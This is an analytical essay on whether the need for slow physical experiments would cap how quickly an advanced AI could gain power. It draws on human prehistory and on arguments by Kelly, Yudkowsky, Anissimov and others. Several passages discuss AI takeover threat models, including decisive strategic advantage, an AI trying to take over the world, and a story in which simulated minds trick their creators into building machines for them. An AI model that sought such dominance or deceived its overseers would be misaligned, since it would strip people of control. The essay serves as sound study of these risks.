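# Whether slow physical experiments would limit how fast advanced AI gains power: the lesson drawn from humanity's slow rise

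## The long delay between modern humans and human dominance, and what is inferred from it

Anatomically modern humans, with skeletons and brains like ours, have existed for about 300,000 years. For nearly all of that time they lived by hunting and gathering, and farming, cities, science and machines arrived only near the end. Some writers cite this delay in arguments about artificial intelligence, reasoning that if intelligence alone brought power, humans should have had it much sooner. They infer that power comes from slow trial and error in the physical world, and that an AI would have to go through the same process however fast it could think. Others answer that the comparison fails for thinkers that are fast, can copy themselves, and start out having read most of what humans have written.

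### The timeline

The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to our species come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. The palaeoanthropologist Jean-Jacques Hublin and colleagues, in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (2017), dated them to 315,000 years ago, give or take 34,000. The faces, jaws and teeth resemble those of living people, but the braincases are more primitive. John Hawks, a palaeoanthropologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, questioned the classification in Scientific American, objecting that Hublin's team had not compared the bones with those of a much older species from Spain. Other early African fossils are younger and vary a good deal in form. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* lists Florisbad in South Africa at about 260,000 years, and Omo Kibish and Herto in Ethiopia at about 195,000 and 160,000. Our species therefore seems to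 have emerged gradually, and 300,000 years ago is only an approximate date for its origin.

The later dates are rough too. Complex tools, ornament and art became widespread somewhere between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The economist Robin Hanson dates farming to about 10,000 years ago and industry to about 200 years ago. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives 12,000 years for farming and perhaps 5,000 for writing. Organised experimental science began in the seventeenth century, about 400 years ago. These dates give the share of our species' existence that had passed before each development. If farming began 12,000 years ago, for example, that share is 288,000 of 300,000 years, or 96 percent.

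| Development | Years ago (rough) | Share of 300,000 years already past |
|---|---|---|
| Complex tools and art widespread | 100,000 to 35,000 | 67 to 88% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 96% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 98.3% |
| Experimental science | 400 | 99.87% |
| Industry | 200 | 99.93% |

Counting from the Omo Kibish fossils instead lowers the share of human history before farming only slightly, to 94 percent. It matters more whether those early people had brains like ours in every relevant respect. For *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) studied casts of the inside of 20 fossil skulls. They found that brain size was already within the present-day range 300,000 years ago. Brain shape changed slowly from long to round and reached the present-day range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, around the time that modern behaviour appears in the archaeological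 record. The title of the Max Planck Society's announcement, *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*, goes a little beyond the evidence, since a skull preserves the outline of a brain but not its wiring.

Still, the finding gives some support to the view that humans rose slowly because they lacked the necessary intelligence. If the brain reached its relevant form only 35,000 years ago, the wait for farming shrinks from 288,000 years to 23,000. But changes in brain shape cannot explain those remaining 23,000 years, or the almost 35,000 years before industry.

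### The chimpanzee comparison

Writers first raised the delay in reply to an older argument. That argument is roughly that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, yet humans dominate the planet and chimpanzees survive only where humans let them. On this view, a modest gain in intelligence brought an enormous gain in power, and a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans might gain as much again.

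The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this line of thought, and his version is more careful than the summary. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better mental algorithms, and less of it to brain size. He also sees a problem in dividing the credit. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate far better, so any part of the Moon landing attributed to population size or writing cannot also be attributed to the individual brain. He answers that the causes work jointly, since chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra.

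One weakness of the comparison is that superior intelligence seems to have brought dominance only once, in a species that also had language and teaching. The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers other animals but identifies no second case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards kill them fairly often, and chimpanzees do not dominate the forest.

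The timeline is the other weakness. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points out that the great leap in ability came between early humans and present-day ones, not when human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. It took thousands of years of cumulative culture, in which people pass on and improve knowledge and techniques over generations, beyond what any one person could invent. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams observes that the height of chimpanzee technology is still a twig for fishing out termites, as it was ten thousand years ago, while humans have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. Yet no human alone could design even a kayak from scratch.

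Vinding adds that a species can go from no cumulative culture to some only once, so an AI could not repeat that step. Yudkowsky had considered this reply and doubted that humans have fully completed the step. People share knowledge slowly and imperfectly through speech and print, whereas AIs might copy whole skills from one to another. He conceded that the first small amount of sharing might have brought most of the benefit. Nobody has a measurement that would settle the disagreement, and the human case cannot supply one, because it shows what happened when sharing began but very little about what happens when sharing becomes nearly perfect.

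### Three claims in the sceptical reply

The sceptical use of the delay is usually stated as a single thought, but it contains three claims:

- Human power grew slowly because it depended on trial and error in the world.
- An AI would depend on trial and error in the same way.
- An AI's advantage over humans would therefore build up slowly.

Even if trial and error held humans back, an AI might avoid much of it by starting with what humans have already learned, such as which plants are poisonous and how to smelt iron. And even if an AI needed new experiments to go further, its advantage could still grow quickly if it needed only a few or could run thousands at once.

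The evidence that culture made humans powerful is good, but it doesn't show that experiments determined how quickly this happened. Culture might have accumulated slowly because populations were small, because skills died with the people who held them, or because the climate kept disrupting human life, and archaeologists have proposed all of these. In a passage of *Better without AI* that a commenter quotes in the LessWrong discussion, David Chapman writes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees, and he credits their later rise to cultural evolution rather than any increase in innate intelligence. This leaves the role of experiments open. The comparison with chimpanzees is also too strong. Another commenter notes that early humans already depended on cooking and grinding their food by methods they had to learn from each other, which no chimpanzee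 did.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to defending the whole argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that human power comes from technology and knowledge, since human biology has changed so little. They expect AI to spread through a loop in which people build applications, use them, and learn from the results. That loop took several decades with electricity, computers and the internet, and they hold that it would slow AI's impact even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. But the loop depends on firms, customers and safety requirements as well as physical tests. It therefore supports a slow spread of AI through the economy better than it supports a limit on what an AI could find out, or do without waiting for customers.

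### Speed, numbers and waiting

A commenter in the same discussion, who thinks culture fully explains the human rise, says an AI could accumulate its own culture faster than humans did, then asks, "But how fast?" Answering that requires separating several meanings of "faster", which the example of baking bread can illustrate.

Suppose a baker wants to perfect a loaf. Mixing, rising and baking take four hours, and the baker then spends an hour tasting the result and deciding what to change. The four hours are the *latency*, the time one experiment takes from start to result. If the oven holds six loaves, the baker can finish six trials every four hours. This is the *throughput*, the number of experiments that can be finished in a given time. A second oven doubles the throughput but doesn't change the latency. If each recipe depends on how the previous loaf turned out, the loaves form a *serial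 chain*, a sequence of experiments in which each needs the result or product of the one before. Ten loaves in such a chain take fifty hours, however many ovens the baker has.

*Thinking speed* determines how long the tasting and deciding takes. A baker who could do it instantly would finish the ten loaves in forty hours instead of fifty. The gain is modest because of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job left at its old speed limits the speed-up of the whole. This baker has reached an *experiment bottleneck*, where progress depends on tests and more thinking adds little. The *number of thinkers* is the number of bakers working on the recipe. Ten of them will have more ideas than one, which helps if there are enough ovens to test the ideas at the same time. *Stored knowledge* is the cookbook. If the answers to eight of the ten questions are already in it, the baker needs only two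 loaves and ten hours, even at the old thinking speed, which saves four times as much time as instant thought would.

Yudkowsky quotes a saying from software development, "Nine women can't have a baby in one month", to argue that faster thinkers are worth more than additional ones. Pregnancy is an awkward example for this argument because a woman who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait nine months. The saying therefore illustrates physical delay at least as well as it illustrates the limits of adding people.

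Yudkowsky has a better argument from physics. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and pass signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he concludes that thinking could run at least a million times faster than ours, as long as it did not have to wait for the outside world. A mind at that speed would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It could do more than 450 years' worth in the four hours it takes to make one loaf of bread, but the yeast would not work any faster. The two sides disagree about whether that much thinking could extract from one loaf what a human baker learns from ten, or could choose the one loaf worth baking.

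Early humans had few thinkers and no records beyond memory, and many of their experiments were slow. Someone who sowed a new kind of seed had to wait a season to see what came up. Because early humans faced all these limits at once, we can't tell from the length of the delay before human dominance alone which one mattered most. An AI would not share all of them.

### How slow is slow

Even if all three sceptical claims are correct, they leave open how slowly an AI would gain power. An AI that covered the human path ten thousand times faster than humans did would take thirty years, which is very fast compared with prehistory but would give a government a long time to prepare a response. The 300,000-year figure does not help to choose between such rates. It shows that intelligence did not bring power immediately under Stone Age conditions, but estimating how much those conditions contributed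 to the delay requires other evidence.

A more useful measure is *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term. This standard is relative, which changes the comparison with prehistory. An AI would start with existing knowledge and factories rather than stone tools, but so would its opponents. People could also use any delay to study what the AI was doing and organise against it, something chimpanzees could not do when humans were gaining power. The experiments that matter are therefore the ones an AI would need to get from its starting point to a lead of this size, and there may be few or many of them.

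Writers take three positions on whether slow physical experiments would limit how fast AI gains power. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, argues that they would, because no amount of thought can replace waiting for physical results. Yudkowsky argues that better minds would need far fewer experiments. He expects an AI to gain first from improving its own software and renting computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, takes an intermediate view, that AI would speed up research and technology by a large but limited factor, enough to leave human institutions little time for trial and error.

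## The case that the physical world sets the pace

The word "thinkism" comes from *Thinkism*, a post that Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, published on his blog, The Technium, in late 2008. Kelly was responding to a scenario in which an AI smarter than any human appears on the internet, takes over the idle computers within hours, works out how proteins fold in a few hours more, and emails rush orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced machinery. Kelly set the AI's arrival on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hopes to live long enough for such an AI to cure ageing. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the next day.

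### Intelligence and work

Kelly accepted that people could build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045, but he objected that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He saw this confusion in the essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which suggested that even humans could probably solve the difficulties involved if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly replied that thinking cannot produce data that nobody has collected.

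Kelly's best example is ageing. He argued that no one could find out how cells age by reading all the published biology and thinking about it. Someone has to run experiments on living things. These take days at the least and often years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, so the obstacle is latency. His other examples are less clear-cut. He wrote that no AI could review past nuclear experiments and come up with working fusion in a day, which is surely right, but a day is very little time. He also wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a particle collider. A collider takes years to build, but once it runs it produces collisions faster than physicists can study them. The delay is mostly in construction, and some of that time is spent on design and fundraising.

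"Nothing new" is too strong. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defends a position close to Kelly's with a fairer example from the same field, the Higgs boson. Theorists correctly predicted the particle by thought alone in 1964, but nobody could be sure they were right until experimenters detected it 48 years later, in 2012.

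In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from a premise much friendlier to AI and asks what would hold science back if machines did nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Accelerators would still have finite beam time, telescopes would still have observing schedules, and someone would still have to prepare specimens and pass safety reviews. These are mostly limits on throughput, which Kelly hardly discussed. DeBardeleben grants that capable AIs would also get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, so the firm limit is narrower than it first looks, namely that models cannot use measurements nobody has made.

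### Why simulation does not remove the wait

An AI might try to avoid the wait by experimenting on a simulated cell. Kelly anticipated this in 2008 and argued that someone must still check the simulation against a real cell, which runs at its own rate. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that the check is necessary because a model runs faster than its subject only by leaving something out. A simulation of every molecule in a human body, he wrote, would run more slowly than the body does. He allowed that simplified models help researchers discard unpromising ideas early.

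A model can safely leave out details that don't affect the answer. Astronomers predict eclipses without modelling the Moon's rocks. In biology, nobody knows beforehand which details matter, but some checks still don't require waiting for new results. Researchers could immediately test a model of ageing against the medical records of people who have already grown old. They can't learn from those records what an untried drug would do over twenty years, and Kelly's point fully applies there.

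In the 2017 essay, Kelly extended the argument by stressing that experiments give contradictory results, which call for further experiments. This makes research look more like a chain of dependent steps than a set of separate tests. He also argued that inventing new kinds of minds takes data and trial and error, so an AI could not create a smarter successor by thinking alone. He may be right, but experiments on software run inside computers, and many of them finish quickly. Luuk treats purely digital work as an exception for this reason.

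### The argument from human history

Kelly did not appeal to prehistory, but others reach a similar conclusion from it. *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?* (a_e_r, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers what the usual arguments about AI risk get wrong. One commenter, seanrson, answered for psychology and anthropology and objected to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Much as Vinding had, seanrson argued that human power came from slow cultural change, not from rapid changes in individual brains.

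Geoffrey Miller, a psychology researcher, replied that human brains are also much larger, and that the two lines separated some six million years ago, which gave humans time to evolve language, teaching and much else. Seanrson agreed and restated the point more narrowly, saying that better brains did not quickly transfer power by themselves, but made possible the cumulative culture that did bring power. This version is hard to fault, but it leaves open how fast an AI could gain power.

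*Limits to Learning*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that data limits any intelligence, whatever it runs on. It claims that humans differ from other apes chiefly in their drive to imitate, and that they copy almost everything clever they do, including counting. New ideas have to be tested because most of them fail. Arctic explorers starved because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of shelter, hunting and clothing. The engineers behind the Moon landings succeeded partly because they had the money to fail at building rockets first. The essay concludes that an AI trying to take over the world would be attempting something unprecedented, so it too would have to fail first, and people would notice.

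AlphaGo Zero, a computer program, surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game go within days. The essay's author replies that the program could generate unlimited data by playing against itself, which isn't possible in the world at large. The author also asks readers whether they would rather have the next fifty years of research papers today or an IQ of 200. Most would probably take the papers, but these contain fifty years of thinking as well as measurements, so the choice doesn't show which of the two is scarcer.

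The essay is weaker in two places. Its author claims that individual humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in intelligence, and Miller's objection applies directly to that claim. The author also accepts that larger neural networks have higher *sample efficiency*, meaning that they learn more from the same data. The author says these gains diminish with size, but the argument depends on how much less data an advanced AI would need, and the essay gives no estimate of that.

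Some of the examples even support the opposite view. The essay mentions that Romans never invented positional numerals and that Einstein never thought of putting wheels on a suitcase. Neither idea required a new experiment, since anyone can check a number system on paper and wheels existed long before Einstein. Luuk's main historical example has a similar problem. Luuk argues that Archimedes was as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked centuries of accumulated knowledge. Some of that knowledge, such as careful observations of the planets and the Michelson–Morley measurements of the speed of light, could not have come from thought alone. But algebraic notation and calculus are products of thought, and a mind that worked a million times faster might have developed them fairly quickly.

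### Skill and practice

These arguments are mostly about discovering facts. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a parallel argument about acquiring skills. Reed disputes the forecast that once AI systems can do AI research, they will soon become superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre.

Reed starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI companies have plenty of practice material for programming, because existing code is the work itself. But the internet has mostly advice and commentary on closing a funding round or negotiating with an armed group. Reed suggests that training on this is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Higher sample efficiency would not help where the relevant data does not exist.

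Reed argues that simulation would not remove the need for real-world experience. An AI in a data centre could not tell whether success in its simulation meant success outside. It would also lack some information about what people want, which they reveal only when someone offers them a real choice. Reed invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to argue that an isolated AI would raise its test scores without becoming much more capable. Reed cites SWE-bench, a test of programming ability on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed concludes that general superintelligence needs "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time".

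Reed warns that the essay is bombastic, and it overstates its case when it claims that the relevant data does not exist. A first-time founder has never closed a funding round but brings some skill from other kinds of persuasion and planning. One commenter on the essay argues that this carry-over can improve suddenly during training, and that companies could first collect experience in industries where it is cheap to get. Reed also needs to defend the word "serial" better, because a thousand copies of an AI could practise in a thousand firms at once and pool what they learned.

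In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that pooling knowledge would work so smoothly. They note that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten and that privacy concerns discourage them from sharing data, so an AI might have to learn complex tasks separately in each organisation. Their chief example compares AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, which further improved performance. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect still harder limits where new knowledge requires experiments on people, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, since societies will not let such experiments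 multiply quickly.

These limits depend heavily on consent. A carmaker accepts them because it wants customers and a licence. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, observes that regulation and public preferences would not restrain harmful uses of AI in the way they restrain helpful ones. Cotra also doubts that AI needs so much real-world practice. As an illustration, she suggests that ten million rounds of video games might cut the number of real cases an AI needs to learn a profession from ten million to ten thousand. Narayanan agrees that such transfer would be evidence against the speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations. He says the most persuasive evidence would be a real-world skill, such as driving or wedding planning, that developers had built mostly in a laboratory.

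### No instant results, or no large acceleration

The claim that the physical world sets the pace has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that even a vastly intelligent AI would not get results immediately. The strong version is that such an AI would not speed up research or technology by much. Most of these writers openly allow for more acceleration than the strong version does.

| Source | What it rules out | What it allows |
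|---|---|---|
| The Technium, 2008 | Discoveries in the first "minute, hour, day or year" | Discovery "hopefully" becomes significantly faster |
| Kelly, 2017 | The same | Discovery "certainly" becomes significantly faster |
| *Limits to Learning* | Takeover by a single AI at the first attempt | A slower and still dangerous rise by many copies |
| Reed | General superintelligence soon after AI automates AI research | Superintelligence later, and a world far from normal in 50 years |
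| Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute | Sudden economic transformation | Transformation over decades |

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the strong claim, but they expect change to take decades largely because of the habits of firms and institutions. Kelly told his readers in 2008 that they need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes. That advice depends on the strong claim, but most of his argument supports only the weak one. The exception is his remark that thinking may be only a small part of science. If thinking took up a fifth of research time, by Amdahl's law even instantaneous thought would make research only 25 percent faster. However, Kelly never estimated the share, and the calculation assumes that better thinking would not change the number of experiments.

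Luuk has a simple model in which that number does change. An agent tests hypotheses to find useful ones, and every test takes the same time. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it goes straight to a useful hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*, the share of hypotheses that are useful. Its chance of success per test is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*.

Suppose one hypothesis in twenty is useful. An agent with β = 0.9 succeeds in 90.5 percent of its tests, and an agent with β = 0.1 in 14.5 percent, so the first is about six times faster. If each test takes a month and an invention needs forty successes, with tests run one at a time, the first agent still needs almost four years, compared with 23 for the second. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long.

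Luuk also shows that as useful hypotheses become rarer, the AI's advantage approaches the ratio of the two values of β, here nine, but never exceeds it. This ceiling is less informative than it sounds because Luuk chose the values. Against a much less capable agent, with β = 0.0009, the same AI finished up to 82 times faster. The agent in the model also picks one hypothesis at a time and can't design a test that is quicker or that settles several questions at once. Luuk describes the simulations as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems, and they illustrate well how the weak claim can be true while the strong one is false.

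### Anissimov's reply to Kelly

Michael Anissimov, a writer sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He argued that better minds would need less data and could speed up the experiments.

To support the claim about data, Anissimov points to inventions that came long after people had the means to make them. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, and microscopes came much later. *Limits to Learning* uses the same kind of evidence to show how little intelligence achieves. Anissimov's reading seems better for the balloon but less convincing for the microscope, since good lenses depend on good glass and much practice in grinding. He adds that half the people in one study recognised Napoleon from a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels,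 about 168 bits. But they already knew Napoleon's face, and human brains specialise in faces. The example shows that prior knowledge can substitute for new data, which helps an AI only in subjects where it has the right prior knowledge.

His evidence that people can speed up research comes from the Second World War. Radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within six years, and he guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than before. But engineers had begun work on radar and jets before the war. Governments also paid for more scientists and far more laboratories, factories and test sites, so the episode is weak evidence of what extra thinking alone could do.

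Anissimov makes a stronger argument about the experiments themselves. He proposes making them faster and smaller, running them in parallel, and choosing them better. He describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. He also suggests that an experimenter could drop a diamond grain the size of a cell inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The smaller experiment would be faster, because a fall of one millimetre takes about a seventieth of a second, while a fall from the tower takes more than three seconds. In biology, Anissimov hopes for artificial chemical networks that imitate a cell at higher speed. However, such a network is another model, and someone would have to check it against real cells.

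Anissimov concedes that physical experiments will still be needed to verify models. But he argues that an AI needs to verify a rule only once and can then use it at full speed, much as engineers design bridges from known laws without testing each law again. That is a good reply to Kelly's point about simulation wherever the rule carries over to new cases. Anissimov also suggests that human "calendar time" would mean no more to a superintelligence than "squirrel time" means to humans. This is a poor reply, since a faster mind would experience the wait for a cell culture as longer.

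The reply therefore doesn't remove delays from processes that nobody can shrink, speed up or reliably simulate, or from experiments that must be done in sequence, however many machines are available. Anissimov supposes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If those ten had to follow one another and each took two years, as a study of ageing in mice might, they would still take twenty years, compared with ten weeks if each took a week.

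## The case that better minds would need far fewer experiments

Anissimov's ratio of ten experiments to a thousand was a guess. Yudkowsky had argued for a much larger reduction five years earlier, in the short story *That Alien Message*, posted online in May 2008. He used the story to make an argument about sample efficiency, claiming that even the best human scientists waste nearly all the information in what they observe, so a better mind could learn the same things from far less.

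### A message from the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. If bright counts as 1 and dim as 0, the Earth receives one bit of information per second.

After a minute and a half, people can see that the bits roughly repeat in a pattern 32 bits long. After five hours, they notice a larger repetition every 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid with 512 cells in each row. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when 256 rows, or about four million bits, have arrived.

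Scientists then have ten years to think about this one grid. Two theories survive, one treating the grid as a projection of five-dimensional objects and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under a simple rule. To catch theories that merely fit the data their inventors had already seen, researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

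When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid, ten years later, forces a major change in the theory of how the objects move. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The grids are frames of a video, sent by slow, rather dim beings who are simulating this Earth on their computer. The humans work out the senders' psychology, persuade them to give access to their internet, and trick laboratories there into building machines for them. This takes half a billion years on Earth, which is three days for the senders.

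In the story, the humans stand for an AI and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might guess the theory from a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

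The story assumes that half a billion years pass in three days, a speed-up of about 60 billion. That is 60,000 times the millionfold speed-up that Yudkowsky later derived from the physics of neurons. A mind running a million times faster than ours would get ten years between frames only if the camera took one picture every five minutes. Many copies thinking at once could make up part of the difference.

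A bigger problem for the argument is that the later frames contribute so much. After ten years of work, a planet full of Einsteins still has two possible theories, and two minutes of new data rule one out. The scientists in the story learn far more from each frame than we would, but they still have to wait for the next one.

### Six substitutes for waiting

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, one of the answers to readers' questions that they published online with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first concede that minds that think a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

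Yudkowsky and Soares compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. By Amdahl's law, no vehicle could cut the trip below an hour. But they think the comparison is too gloomy, because better thinking can reduce the need for experiments, whereas a faster car can't shorten the hour in the shop. They list six ways to reduce that need. A manufacturer who wants to know which of several new paints will last ten years outdoors could use all six.

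The manufacturer's easiest option is to look for the answer in old data. Some houses already have paints with similar ingredients, and their condition may be enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the manufacturer can look for a faster test that is about as reliable, such as a chamber where strong ultraviolet light, heat and water do years of damage in months. It could also run many weaker tests at once. One panel left outside for three months will hardly fade, but careful measurements of a thousand panels might reveal a small average difference between two paints.

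The manufacturer can also combine tests by varying the pigment, binder and thickness across one batch of panels, rather than one at a time, and then working out what each contributed. The results are harder to untangle, but that matters little if the manufacturer can do a lot of thinking quickly. A machine that paints, exposes and photographs panels day and night, without waiting for a technician, would speed things up too. And sometimes the manufacturer can skip the test. If it can't tell whether sunlight or damp will do more damage, it can make a paint that resists both.

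Human researchers already use all of these methods successfully, but how well the methods work depends on what the researchers know. The chamber is useful only if it causes the same damage as ten ordinary years, and someone had to establish that by leaving panels outside for ten years. A thousand weak tests will average out random errors, but not an error that they all share. A paint that resists sun and damp will still fail if it is attacked by a fungus that nobody considered. I therefore expect the savings to be largest in fields that people already understand fairly well, and smallest where the thing being tested is new.

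As practical evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes. Programmers can test a change in minutes, so they release rough versions and fix what breaks. A probe is hard to repair after launch, so engineers plan much more carefully and include general-purpose instruments that they can later use to study new questions. People do substitute thought for trials when trials become harder to run. But engineers also spend years testing a probe's parts in vacuum chambers and on shaking tables, so easier trials on the ground replace some of the harder ones in space.

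### The genome and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer two historical cases. One is the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, which they present as an example of people noticing and removing bottlenecks. By their account, the planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion. They say it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after using better methods to map most of the genome in the final two years.

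The burst of progress came somewhat earlier than that. The project announced a draft of most of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before it declared the work complete in April 2003, and researchers did not finish the last 8 percent or so until 2022. Better machines greatly sped up the reading, but the project still took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, which is only about 15 percent faster, and the planners presumably expected methods to improve. Reading DNA is also a favourable case for speeding up work, because laboratories can read different stretches at the same time and in almost any order. The project is good evidence that clever people can raise throughput, but it involved few long series of steps in which each had to wait for the one before.

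The other case is general relativity, which predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about one two-thousandth of a degree. British astronomers confirmed this during the solar eclipse of May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, and that this delay held up no real progress.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts that Einstein published the finished equations in 1915, so the wait for confirmation was less than four years, not eight. Eight years is right only if we count from 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction that gave half the correct bending of starlight. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to test that prediction in August 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned them. With good photographs, they would probably have found that Einstein was wrong. He corrected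 the figure in 1915 by working on the theory, without any new measurement of starlight. That correction supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than their own version of the story does.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that careful thinkers did not need the eclipse to accept general relativity. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and the theory explains about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century that Newton's theory could not. Many scientists gave this evidence less weight because the data were older than the theory, a habit that Yudkowsky and Soares regard as a crutch for people prone to hindsight and cheating. They have a point, since the date of a measurement doesn't affect how well it supports a theory, provided that nobody adjusted the theory to fit. But astronomers had needed many decades of observations to measure Mercury's orbit so precisely, so the reasoning that made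 the eclipse test less necessary still relied on a large stock of earlier observations.

Einstein's next step is awkward for both sides. In 1917 he applied his equations to the whole universe and found that they did not allow it to be static, so he added a term that kept it static. In 1929 Edwin Hubble established that the light of distant galaxies is stretched in proportion to their distance, which means that the universe is expanding. A bolder reasoner could have predicted this twelve years earlier. Yet Einstein had the right equations and still reached the wrong answer, and he changed his mind only after telescope observations contradicted it.

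Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilisation could have found quicker tests, such as comparing clocks on satellites, which takes less than a day. But someone must first build the rockets and the clocks. As an example of a design that works whether or not the theory is right, they say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The usual history is a little different. An experimental satellite launched in 1977 carried an atomic clock with a relativistic correction that engineers could switch on. They left it off for about twenty days, measured the drift, and then switched it on. The design let them launch before everyone agreed about the theory, but they still ran the test.

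### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist examined the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 LessWrong post. The physicist grants that an ideal reasoner would learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some marks vanish on one side while others appear on the other. These changes are enough to suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up.

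Three frames of video are too few to test even the law that falling objects accelerate steadily. At thirty frames a second, an apple that starts from rest has fallen about 0.5 centimetres by the second frame and 2.2 by the third. These positions fit a constant acceleration, but so would any other three, because a parabola can pass through any three such points. The fourth frame is the first that could prove the law wrong, by showing the apple somewhere other than 4.9 centimetres down. Further frames soon add much less, and the physicist asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000.

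Newton's law of gravity, under which all masses attract each other, is much harder to find because two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds from their mutual attraction. (The post gives about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

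General relativity would be even harder to infer from webcam footage. Its predictions for an object falling near the Earth's surface differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, while a single webcam pixel might cover a millimetre.

Many other theories fit the same three frames. The ground might pull equally on everything, or objects might speed up downwards by nature, while Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. The camera might also be aboard an accelerating spaceship. General relativity makes this hard to exclude, because it starts from the principle that no experiment in a small enough space can distinguish gravity from acceleration. The physicist reveals that both pictures in the post, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics made by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor general relativity.

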